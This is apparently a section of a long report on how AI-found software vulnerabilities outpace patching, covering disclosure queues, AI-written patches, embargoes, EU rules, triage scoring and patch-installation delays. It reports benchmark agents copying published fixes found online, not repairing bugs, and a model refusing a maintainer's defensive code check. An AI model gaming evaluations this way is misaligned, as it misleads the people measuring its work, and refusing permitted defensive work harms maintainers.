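Anthropic can shorten the queue by skipping the outside check, which some maintainers have asked it to do. Of the 5,087 reports in November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 directly, with a warning that they might include false alarms. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single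 month of 2026. About three quarters contained something worth looking at, so he could not ignore them. He said CVE numbers, which used to arrive in two or three days, now took three or four weeks, and rclone was releasing fixes before it had numbers for them. Scanning tools that look for CVE numbers may not flag such a release as urgent.

In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably leaves out flaws still unpatched at the time, and the programme was only weeks old, so it could hardly have included slow repairs. Two weeks is a fair estimate of how long a repair takes once a maintainer gets to it, but not of how long a typical report waits for a fix.

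Companies repairing their own code were much quicker. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They owned the code, had people paid to maintain it, and didn't need to negotiate disclosure with outsiders. Their repairs may also have been easier. Anthropic didn't say how serious the flaws were, and a company changing a program that runs only on its own servers doesn't have to make the fix work on other people's machines, as curl's maintainers do.

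### How AI writes a patch

If models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, defenders can have models write the repairs too. A patching agent usually starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It runs the input, reads the crash report and works backwards to the mistake, which may be far from the line where the program crashed. It then changes the code, rebuilds the program and runs the input again. If the crash is gone, the agent runs the project's regression tests, which check that existing features still work. If the program still crashes or a test fails, the agent tries again. Once the patch passes both checks, a maintainer reviews it.

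Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, wrote that giving an agent reliable ways to make both checks "dramatically improves the quality of its output". But they described passing the tests as the minimum for a plausible patch, and advised maintainers to review AI patches as strictly as any others. Mozilla's engineers valued the patches suggested with Anthropic's bug reports, though they wrote their own fixes. Even a patch that isn't good enough to ship can evidently save time, because it shows the maintainer where the finder thinks the mistake is.

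The largest public test of automatic patching was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs written in C and Java. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the scoring was meant to reflect how much developer time each submission would save. A patch earned up to six points, and an input proving that a flaw existed earned at most two.

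In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on old N-days. Together, the competing systems found 54 and patched 43, or 68% of the total, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had patched 25%. Patches took an average of 45 minutes.

DARPA also gave an average cost of $152 per task, but this is not the average cost of a patch, because a task could be as small as judging whether an alert was genuine. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That comes to roughly $6,600 for each flaw that at least one of them patched, including the cost of searching for the flaws and of several teams doing the same work.

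The systems did less well on flaws that nobody had planted. They found 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java, and produced patches for 11, all in Java. Six flaws are too few to show that AI couldn't repair real C code in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But many of the memory errors that attackers exploit occur in C programs, so the 68% may overstate how well the systems could have repaired them.

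### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

An input that triggers a flaw shows one way to reach it. An agent patching the flaw can block that input but leave other ways open, or it can close them all by disabling something users need. Either patch would pass a test that only checks for the original crash.

Earlier tools were poor at writing fixes. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites work by Bui and colleagues, who found that such tools produced testable patches for about 20% of real vulnerabilities. Only about 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking anything, so the tools repaired roughly one vulnerability in eleven. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 24.8% of the patches written by language models were fully correct, and just over half neither removed the flaw nor kept the program working properly. Another 10.3% kept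 the program working but left the flaw in place.

That last group is the most dangerous. A maintainer who sees the program working normally may ship the patch and tell users they are safe. Attackers can also study the patch to find the flaw, which is still there even for users who updated on the first day.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests that each project's developers had added with their own fix, to find out how much the usual tests miss. One bug was in a PHP function that lists the numbers between two endpoints. PHP crashed if one endpoint was a number and the other an empty array. The developers fixed how the function classifies its inputs by type. A more defensive patch would reject any mixture of types at the point where the crash occurs. Both patches stop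 the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But the defensive one also rejects a number paired with a digit written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept, and only the developers' new test catches this error.

Across the 112 bugs, models could often stop the crash, but their patches seldom passed the developers' tests, and newer models did only slightly better on those tests. Le and colleagues ran their main experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so current models may do better. A patch can also fail a developer's test and still be secure, as the defensive PHP patch would be. The study is therefore better evidence that AI patches break intended behavior than that they leave vulnerabilities unfixed.

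The researchers also found that an agent could score well without repairing anything itself. Some agents with internet access looked up the bug's number and copied the published fix. In other cases, the project's version history could contain the later fix. Telling the agent how to build and test a C program raised its success at stopping crashes by about 20%, so two studies of the same model can get different results because one gave it better instructions.

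People make these mistakes as well. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) reports a small pilot in which people worked on patches without AI. They produced an effective fix in seven of 16 attempts, ran out of time in five, and twice produced a fix that only appeared to work. Sixteen attempts are too few for a comparison with AI, but a maintainer with 40 reports to get through can also miss a bad fix.

Better validation would test a patch against many inputs that reach the same flaw. The AI Cyber Challenge did this in its final by running each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, and *PatchIsland* (2026) adds that the organisers then checked the patches by hand. A second agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning could try to exploit the patched program and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The tests should also include legitimate inputs close to the dangerous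 one, because defensive patches tend to break these. To find out whether AI saves maintainers time, researchers would need to ask maintainers whether they would accept each patch, then count how many the maintainers later had to correct.

Even then, attackers would still find it easier to check their work than defenders would. One successful run shows that an exploit works, while a patch has to withstand every input an attacker might try without breaking anything else. Faster models don't remove that difference, which is one reason a maintainer can't safely publish patches as fast as an agent writes them.

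### Fixes that attackers can see before users get them

A finished fix can take weeks to reach a release. In an open-source project, developers usually add it to the public code first, so that other people can review it and automated systems can test it on different machines. The project then combines it with other changes, has volunteers test early versions, and releases everything together. For closed software, most of this happens inside the company, and attackers first see the fix on release day.

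The 19-day median wait for Firefox patches was far longer than Mythos Preview needed to write an exploit. Mozilla's move from monthly to roughly weekly small updates shortens that wait. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day and ships with the next update, it waits about 15 days on average under a monthly schedule and three or four under a weekly one. Testing adds to both. Weekly updates remove most of the wait, but they still leave an attacker enough time to write an exploit, and they give engineers less time to notice that a fix has broken something. Xiao and colleagues noted that Mozilla can also ship an urgent fix separately.

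Other projects could hide the fix until users can install it, though each way of doing so makes open development harder.

- **Developing the fix in private.** A small group writes and reviews the change where outsiders can't see it. Fewer people check it, and the project may not be able to use its public testing systems. Contributors also have to trust a group whose work they can't inspect.
- **Releasing the code and the update together.** This works well for a browser that updates itself. It does less for a library that hundreds of other products include, because each of those products needs its own update after the code is public.
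- **Making the change less revealing.** Developers can describe a security fix in neutral words, mix it with routine changes or hold back the test that triggers the flaw. Companies that maintain their own copies of the software may then fail to recognise a fix they urgently need.

The third option now offers the least protection. Mythos Preview triggered most of the Firefox flaws without seeing the developers' tests or the advisories. Vague wording might still delay an attacker who has to pick out the security fixes, but the attacker can pay to have a model examine every change. Private development followed by simultaneous release protects users much better, at least for projects that control how their users get updates.

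### Embargoes and rumours

Private development depends on an embargo, an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to keep it secret until a set date. Embargoes let several organisations prepare at once. For example, the curl project has warned Linux distributors of coming fixes since 2011 so that they can offer the update on the day curl announces the flaw. The rules for these warnings allow at most ten days' notice.

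In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, questioned whether embargoes still give defenders any extra time. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers, that let outsiders request files from outside the folder a server was meant to share. A user had found the flaw with Claude Fable and reported it privately. Before looking at the details, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to check how the affected code handled file paths. Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and the agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute.

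Madhavapeddy then published a proposed fix so that more people could review it. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates this to 14 August, three days after the report. Within about ten minutes of publication, somebody was probing Madhavapeddy's website for that kind of flaw. The release followed about a week later.

Neither finding quite shows that a rumour is enough. The agent knew which code to search and what kind of mistake to look for, which is more than most rumours contain, and the flaw was simple. The probes came after the fix was public, so they are evidence about visible patches. They may also have been a coincidence, since attackers constantly scan websites for such flaws and Madhavapeddy gave no figures for an ordinary day. The timing and the close match make a connection plausible, but one website's logs can't establish it.

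There is better evidence for the broader point that hints have become more valuable. Madhavapeddy notes that GPT-4's success rate in the 2024 study by Fang and colleagues fell from 87% to 7% without descriptions of the flaws. Much less detail may now be enough. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison concluded that current embargo practices don't seem to work when flaws are discovered this quickly, and that open-source projects need new ones.

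Others defend the old practice. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued on behalf of the Linux company Red Hat that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, described a case from November in which a security company had less than a day's notice of a serious flaw and used the time to build protections and write to customers. Other companies then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

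The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Keeping a flaw secret for a day can do a lot of good if everyone who knows about it is preparing a defence. An agent could find the flaw within minutes of getting a hint, but it still needs the hint. Each extra day or participant makes a leak more likely, as the PHP maintainers discovered in October. This favours short embargoes with few members, and advance notices that give the timing of an urgent update without naming the component.

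Madhavapeddy's proposals include private development and continuous shipping, according to a reader's comment under *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). He also wants "virtual patching", in which a network service blocks the attack before the software itself has a fix. Continuous shipping suits Google, which can send small updates straight to Chrome users. Madhavapeddy points out that OCaml's maintainers don't control the machines where people run their software.

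The curl project, by contrast, has given up secrecy for less serious flaws. Its disclosure policy now lets people report anything below high severity in public, and the maintainers have required this since 26 October 2026. Reports of more serious flaws still go privately to a few trusted people. The maintainers made the change because they were overwhelmed, and they hope outsiders will help judge reports and check fixes. They also expect help in catching incomplete fixes, since researchers already use AI tools to search each new set of curl fixes for mistakes.

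Maintainers who discuss flaws in public before releasing a fix accept that attackers will have longer to exploit them. Because curl normally releases a new version every eight weeks, a medium-severity flaw could be public for most of that time before users get the fix. Public discussion may still be the better choice for a project that can't keep up with its private reports, because secrecy doesn't protect users from a flaw that nobody has time to repair. It would be a poor model for a company that has the staff to fix such flaws quickly.

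### What European law now requires

Commercial makers have less freedom over what they disclose and when. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. They have 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The duty covers products that were already on the market when it took effect.

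Under this rule, manufacturers have to report a flaw only when they have reliable evidence of a real attack. A manufacturer doesn't have to report anything if it learns from a laboratory that a model can exploit its product, or if it has a thousand unconfirmed AI findings. The act therefore gives authorities earlier news of attacks but does little about the backlog that Glasswing revealed. The reports also spread knowledge of flaws that may have no fix yet, although the national team that receives a report can delay passing it on for security reasons.

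None of these deadlines applies to the fix itself. From 11 December 2027, when most of the act's other duties and its fines take effect, manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities "without delay" and, where technically feasible, ship security updates separately from new features. Separate updates could shorten the patch gap because a small security fix needs less testing than a release full of new features and gives customers fewer reasons to delay installing it. Volunteers who publish software outside any commercial activity are exempt, so a company that builds its product on their code may have to find or write the fix itself.

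## Deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first

When vendors ship fixes sooner, the organisations that run their software have more updates to install, and few have the staff to install them all at once. There were about 100,000 CVEs in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025 (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, had predicted about 59,000 in February and 66,000 in June. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that FIRST's researchers attributed the increase to changes in how people find and report flaws rather than to worse software.

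Google counted 10,740 disclosures in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). Spending ten minutes on each would take about 58 hours of work a day. An organisation can ignore flaws in software it doesn't run, if it has an accurate list of what it does run. Each remaining patch may still need testing, a restart or a night when nobody is using the system.

Triage is worthwhile because attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws, according to VulnCheck. An organisation that fixed flaws in order of publication would spend nearly all its effort on ones that nobody has attacked. However, even if that share stays steady, the number of attacked flaws rises as the total grows. VulnCheck added 495 to its catalogue in the first half of the year, and KIberblick gives a total of 1,363 by mid-November. If the two figures count the same thing, additions rose from about 80 a month in the first half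 to nearly 200 a month after June.

### What each tool measures

| Tool | What it measures | Main inputs | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | Severity, from 0 to 10 | Whether an attack works over a network, whether it needs a login or a victim's help, and what damage it does | Whether anyone is attacking |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | Estimated chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days | Past attacks, published exploit code, and the flaw's product, age and description | New attack methods, and attacks that sensors miss |
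| KEV lists | Whether someone has already exploited the flaw | Evidence from investigators and decoy systems | Flaws that attackers haven't used yet, or have used unseen |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | How urgently an organisation should act | Exploitation so far, ease of automation, technical impact, and effects on the organisation's work and the public | Which of two flaws in the same category to fix first |
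| Vendor's exploitability rating | How likely the vendor thinks exploitation is | The judgement of the vendor's engineers | Attackers with abilities the engineers didn't expect |

CVSS is the most familiar of these tools and is often misused as a measure of risk. The published score normally describes the flaw itself, so it is the same for a web server facing the internet and a test machine in a locked room. Too many flaws also get high scores. Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) counted 8,539 new CVEs with scores of 7 or more in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, but only 40 newly exploited vulnerabilities. Rapid7 counts exploited flaws much more narrowly than VulnCheck does, but even if all 40 were among the 8,539, they would make up less than 1% of the fixes for a team that fixed every high-scoring flaw.

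An EPSS score is a probability, which makes it more useful for planning. If an organisation has 300 flaws that each score 1%, it should expect attackers to exploit about three of them somewhere in the world within a month. The score doesn't show whether those attackers will target the organisation or whether its firewall would stop them. FIRST, which maintains both scoring systems, intends them for different purposes, so a flaw can reasonably score 9.8 on CVSS and close to zero on EPSS.

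KEV lists give the strongest evidence that a flaw has been exploited, but that evidence arrives last. An organisation that patches only listed flaws relies on someone else to be attacked first, notice the attack and report it. CISA's list also omits most of the flaws that VulnCheck sees attackers exploit on its decoy systems.

SSVC uses a decision tree instead of a score. Someone answers a few questions about the flaw and the organisation, and the answers lead to an action. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* lists the possible actions as "track", "attend" and "act". This lets a manager see why a flaw is urgent and challenge a particular answer.

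In June 2026, CISA used this approach to set new patching deadlines for US federal agencies. The deadlines in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) depend on four questions: whether the vulnerable machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack, and whether success gives partial or total control. CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out the first. According to Smith's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026), an agency must fix a flaw with the worst answer to all four within three days. It must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

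Agencies had 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, chose the same date for its matching rules. The directive also tells agencies to defer work on low-risk flaws, which may matter as much as the three-day limit, because staff need to free up time to meet that limit.

AI could make it less useful to ask whether an attack can be automated. After the PaperCut campaign, in which AI agents broke into hundreds of servers, it is harder to name a remote attack that nobody could automate. If the answer becomes yes for almost every flaw, the question will no longer help defenders separate urgent flaws from the rest, and more flaws will get the shortest deadlines.

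### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that an organisation fixes. Efficiency is the share of its fixes that go to exploited flaws. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 open flaws, attackers will exploit 20 of them, and the staff can fix 100. A ranking that puts 16 of the 20 among the first 100 has 80% coverage and 16% efficiency.

If a team can fix 100 flaws and attackers exploit only 20, even a perfect ranking has an efficiency of just 20%, so 16% is close to the best possible. If attackers exploit 200 flaws instead, a perfect ranking has an efficiency of 100% but covers only half of them.

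| Flaws that attackers will exploit | Ranking | Exploited flaws among 100 fixes | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random | About 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | Good | 16 | 80% | 16% |
| 20 | Perfect | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 200 | Perfect | 100 | 50% | 100% |

Triage therefore fails when attackers exploit more flaws than an organisation can fix. A better score can't help then, and the organisation has to install patches faster or protect the remaining systems another way. At VulnCheck's rate of 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 14 of the 1,000 flaws, so exploitation would have to become about seven times as common before this organisation reached its limit. An organisation that could fix only 20 flaws is much closer to that limit.

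These figures don't account for when each flaw is fixed, which matters more as attackers get faster. Suppose the staff make their 100 fixes at five a day over 20 working days, and the 16 exploited flaws are spread evenly through the list. If attacks on all 16 begin after four working days, as they might in a fast campaign, the staff will have fixed only about three of them. Coverage when the attacks begin is then roughly 15%, although the month-end report would show 80%. To protect against fast attackers, a ranking has to put as many of the exploited flaws as possible in the first 20 places, not just the first 100.

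### Ratings that assume human attackers

In each advisory, Microsoft rates how likely the flaw is to be exploited, and customers use the rating to decide which fixes can wait. In the N-day study by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of the 14 Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and for five of the seven with higher ratings. With so few flaws, the difference between the groups may be chance, but a low rating didn't mean that the model would find a flaw hard to trigger.

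Xiao and colleagues mention only one low-rated flaw through which the model took full control, but their totals imply there were others. The model took full control through eight flaws and had a proof of concept for only five higher-rated flaws, so at least three of the eight must have had low ratings, unless the model took control through a flaw it had failed to trigger in the earlier test.

The study concludes that Microsoft's system is calibrated to human researchers and may need to change. That is a fair reading, but the study measured what a model can do, while Microsoft predicts what attackers will do. The study didn't examine whether criminals ever used the 14 flaws. Since attackers use so few flaws, Microsoft may still prove right about most of the 14.

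Ratings would be more useful if vendors ran a capable model on each patch before release and based the rating on whether the model gained full control, how long it took and how much it cost. Raising the rating of every flaw that a model can trigger wouldn't solve Microsoft's problem, because Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 and nearly all of them would get the same label. Attackers could also use the more detailed ratings to decide which patches to start with, but they can already see which flaws Microsoft considers most exploitable, and they can run their own models.

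EPSS has a different weakness. It learns from past attacks, so its scores can lag behind changes in what attackers do. Suppose attackers have rarely used a certain kind of memory flaw unless somebody had published an exploit, because writing one took an expert several weeks. EPSS learns to give these flaws a low score when no exploit is public. If AI then makes the exploits quick to write, attackers may start using these flaws, but the scores won't reflect the change until defenders detect the attacks, link them to the right CVEs, and FIRST trains a new version of the model. FIRST has released new versions a year or more apart.

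FIRST also recalculates the scores every day, which helps when someone publishes exploit code. According to KIberblick, the security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which a proof of concept was publicly available began within 48 hours of its publication, so a score that rose the same day would give defenders useful warning. If an attacker gets an exploit from a model and keeps it private, there is no published code to raise the score, and it may stay low until the attacks begin.

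The lag can also make predictions too pessimistic. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones has halved since late 2023, mainly because the number published has grown so much. A model trained on the older data would tend to overestimate the danger of an average new flaw, and it might underestimate the danger of the few kinds that AI has made much easier to exploit. An average accuracy figure could hide both errors.

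### Reports that maintainers have to check

Software maintainers have to do a different kind of triage, because they must decide whether a reported flaw is real before anyone can rank it. Garrity lists what they have to find out:

- whether the report describes a vulnerability or an ordinary bug
- whether an attacker can reach the affected component
- whether someone has already reported the flaw
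- whether it lies outside the project's security boundary, meaning that the software never promised to prevent it

At curl, reports of real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities have largely replaced reports of invented bugs. The newer reports are more useful because the project can fix the bugs, but they probably take longer to assess because a maintainer can't dismiss them at a glance.

Duplicate reports are increasing as more people run similar models on the same code. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of its findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, according to VulnCheck. Software could catch some duplicates by comparing each flaw's location and the input that triggers it. But it could miss reports that describe the same mistake from different places in the code, or wrongly match different mistakes that crash a program at the same line.

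AI reports also tend to exaggerate severity. Garrity examined the findings in Anthropic's September ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%, so they must have downgraded at least 44% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical. Garrity suspects that Anthropic used a generic prompt rather than one written by a specialist in severity ratings.

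This seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier report of 89% agreement between security contractors and the model, but both the samples and the raters were different. A contractor can judge what a flaw does in a test, while a maintainer knows how people use the software and which protections surround it. Maintainers may also prefer a lower rating for their own project's mistakes. To find out how much of the gap is Claude's error, researchers could ask independent specialists to rate the same findings without seeing either score.

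Exaggerated severity ratings do more harm since Anthropic announced that its disclosure deadline will depend on severity. If a maintainer considers a flaw moderate but Anthropic rates it high, the maintainer gets 30 days instead of 45 and may have to postpone more important work. The curl project also uses severity to decide which reports to handle in private. According to KIberblick, more than 90% of its reports in recent years were below high severity and so belong in the public queue. Overrating a flaw adds work for the few people who handle private reports, while underrating a serious one exposes it before there is a fix.

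Maintainers could save time by prioritizing sources that have usually been right, but they would need accuracy figures calculated the same way each month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives Anthropic's totals for two dates. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368, but the number of valid ones rose by 1,433. New reviews alone can't explain the larger increase in valid findings, so Anthropic must have reclassified some older findings or changed how it counts them. Either may be justified, but the rise in reported accuracy from 91.4% to 94.2% isn't good evidence that the reports got better.

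### The National Vulnerability Database

Most organisations rely on others for the facts about each CVE, and many use the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs. The NVD copies new CVE records within about an hour, and analysts then "enrich" them by adding severity scores and lists of affected products. Scanning tools use the product lists to match a flaw to the software on a machine. Without these lists, a scanner may miss a flaw or a person may have to do the matching.

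NIST used to try to enrich every CVE. It enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but a backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing. On 15 April 2026, it began enriching only CVEs that meet certain criteria and labeling the others "lowest priority" (NIST, 2026). It also moved backlogged CVEs published before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. If NIST keeps up its 2025 pace, it will enrich fewer than half of this year's CVEs.

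The first criterion is whether a flaw appears on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026). That is a sensible use of limited staff, but some of the database's best information then arrives only after an attack. NIST concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and lets users request enrichment by email. Unlike a large bank, a small school probably has no one to send that email.

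NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the organisation that issued the CVE has already supplied one. That organisation is often the software's vendor. Not all vendors rate their flaws honestly, and customers have lost an independent check on vendors' scores.

In August NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to modernise the database, including how to use AI. The request closed on 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated". In September CISA published its own plan for better CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). For now, the selective system remains in place, although CISA's assessments of exploitation, automation and impact supply some of the missing information.

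The publication times in CVE records are also unreliable. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reported that MITRE, which issues some CVEs itself, has acknowledged wrong publication times in 87% of its recent records and plans to retire the system responsible in 2027. An error of a few hours makes no difference to a median of 80 days, but it could matter a great deal when researchers check whether attackers exploited a flaw on the day it became public, or when an organisation counts a three-day deadline from the published time.

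### Reachability and automatic confirmation

A product can contain a vulnerable library without using the vulnerable part. Reachability analysis looks for a path to the flaw from input an attacker controls, such as text entered in a web form. A tool can do this by tracing which functions call which others, or by monitoring the program as it runs. If it finds no path, the organisation may be able to postpone the fix.

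Both approaches can miss a path. Programs sometimes choose which function to call only while running, which is hard to predict from the code, and watching a program shows only the features used during the test. Whether a vulnerability is reachable also depends on the system's settings. In the campaign Unit 42 investigated, an exploit failed on three vulnerable systems because none had the form it needed. Those systems would have become reachable if an employee had added one, so a decision to postpone a fix should be rechecked whenever the configuration changes.

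Automatic exploit confirmation gives stronger evidence by attacking an isolated copy of the software. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built *AXE*, which does this for web applications. It receives the suspected type of flaw, the file and lines where the flaw may be, the source code and a running copy of the application. One AI agent plans the attack, a second answers questions about the code, and a third sends requests to the application. If an attempt fails, the planner revises its approach. If one succeeds, a separate program checks the result, for example by looking for a changed database record, and another agent writes instructions for reproducing the attack.

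Sajadi and colleagues tested AXE on 40 critical flaws from 2024, with up to five attempts at each:

| System | What it received | Flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI tools | The running application only | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| A single agent | The type and location of the flaw, source code and running application | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| AXE | The same as the single agent | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The comparison suggests that both the extra information and the division of work helped. Of the 12 successful reports, 11 included instructions that reproduced the attack, which is what a maintainer needs most. In a separate case study, AXE started from an ordinary code scanner's imprecise warnings, confirmed a known flaw, and wrote an exploit for another flaw that the developers had fixed without announcing it.

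All 40 flaws were real, however, so AXE failed to confirm 70% of genuine vulnerabilities. Sajadi and colleagues therefore do not count a failed attempt as evidence against a report, and they leave the report for manual review. If a maintainer received 100 reports, 50 of them real, AXE would confirm 15 at this success rate. The maintainer could start with those, but a person would still have to check the other 85. The researchers also located each flaw by hand using patches, advisories and public exploits, but real reports are often less precise.

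Newer models may do considerably better, because models have become much better at writing exploits. But defenders need permission, such as Anthropic's Defense Access, to use them for this work. A public model may refuse to build the exploit a volunteer needs to confirm that a vulnerability is exploitable, while an attacker can avoid such refusals by using an open-weight model.

### How to test a triage method

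The most useful advance would be a tool that reliably shows which flaws can wait. Current tools are better at showing that a flaw is dangerous, by pointing to an attack or a working exploit, than at showing that it is harmless on a particular system. Since attackers use so few flaws, safely ruling out half of all flaws would save more work than finding a few more dangerous ones. The tool would also have to produce a result within hours of the patch's release and explain the result well enough for an administrator to notice a wrong assumption about the network.

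Researchers should test vulnerability rankings against future attacks rather than past ones. They could record each tool's ranking on the day a patch comes out and compare it with evidence of attacks after three days, a week, a month and a year. They should allow each tool the same number of fixes, and count a fix only if the organisation could have installed it before the first known attack. They should also report results separately for flaws without public exploit code, because a predictor trained on human attackers is most likely to fail on those.

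A ranking can also change the attacks it is meant to predict. If many organisations patch the top flaws, attackers may move to flaws further down the list, which would make the ranking look less accurate than it was. Researchers could run unpatched decoy systems to see which flaws attackers still try to exploit, though these would miss careful attackers who choose their targets.

Tools that check reports need a test set that mixes real vulnerabilities with duplicates, ordinary bugs and convincing false reports, in roughly the proportions that maintainers receive. The test should confirm that an exploit used the reported flaw rather than another one nearby. Skilled people with the best available models should try to exploit the flaws that a tool marks as safe to fix later, using a copy of the real system, and researchers should repeat this when a much stronger model comes out. Researchers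 should also measure how many hours maintainers spend handling reports with and without the tool, because a long report on every finding could take more time to read than the tool saves.

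## Installing fixes sooner and protecting systems that cannot be patched

Ranking vulnerabilities helps only if organisations then install the patches, and they have become slower at doing so. Among the roughly 13,000 organisations covered by Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, according to Help Net Security. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before.

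### How long installation takes

Other sources give very different medians. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws with known attacks and 107 days for the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days, based on records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon.

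| Source | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | Detection of the flaw | Repair, apparently on one machine | 9 days (median) |
| Verizon | Detection of the flaw, apparently | Full repair | 43 days (median) |
| Moody's | Public disclosure | Repair | 87 days (median, exploited flaws) |
| Windows Autopatch | Release of the patch | Patch reaches 90% of enrolled devices | 7 days, with a forced restart on day 11 |
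| Firefox | Fix appears in public code | Release of the update | 19 days (median) |

Qualys's nine days and Verizon's 43 days can both be right if Qualys counts each machine separately and Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has patched it everywhere. If a company patches 90 of 100 affected laptops within nine days of finding a flaw and the last ten on day 43, the typical laptop took nine days or less, but the company took 43. Moody's starts counting when a flaw becomes public, so its figure also includes any time before an organisation notices that it has the flaw.

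Verizon's median of 43 days also presumably leaves out unfinished repairs, since most of the flaws on CISA's list have no completion date if organisations fully fixed only 26% of them. The 19 days for Firefox cover an earlier part of the patch gap, before users have a fix to install.

All these delays are much longer than the hours a model needs to write an exploit. Xiao and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any device on Autopatch's schedule had received the patch. Attackers still have to find victims, and the mass attack on PaperCut servers came four to five days after the advisory. But at the pace Qualys measured, more than half of vulnerable machines would typically still be unpatched by then.

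Verizon blames the slowdown on workload, saying there are "often too many vulnerabilities and not enough time" (quoted in CyberScoop). The number of flaws on CISA's list that organisations had to patch rose by nearly half in 2025, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Tenable, which sells security software, also found that more than half of affected machines remained unpatched in nearly every product category it examined.

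Abbasi takes up Verizon's suggestion that patching may have a maximum speed, a "speed of light", when it depends on human approval, and concludes that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap. The data don't support a fixed limit very well. Over four years, the number of listed flaws on individual machines in Qualys's records grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. The share still open fell from about 45% to 35%, though it was lower in 2024, at 27%. By the end of the period, organisations were repairing roughly nine times as many flaws within four weeks as at the start, though part of that growth may come from Qualys monitoring more machines.

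Researchers could make such figures comparable by tracking the same flaws and organisations from the day each patch came out. They should report the share of machines still unpatched after one day, three days, a week and a month, and include machines that were never patched.

### When waiting makes sense

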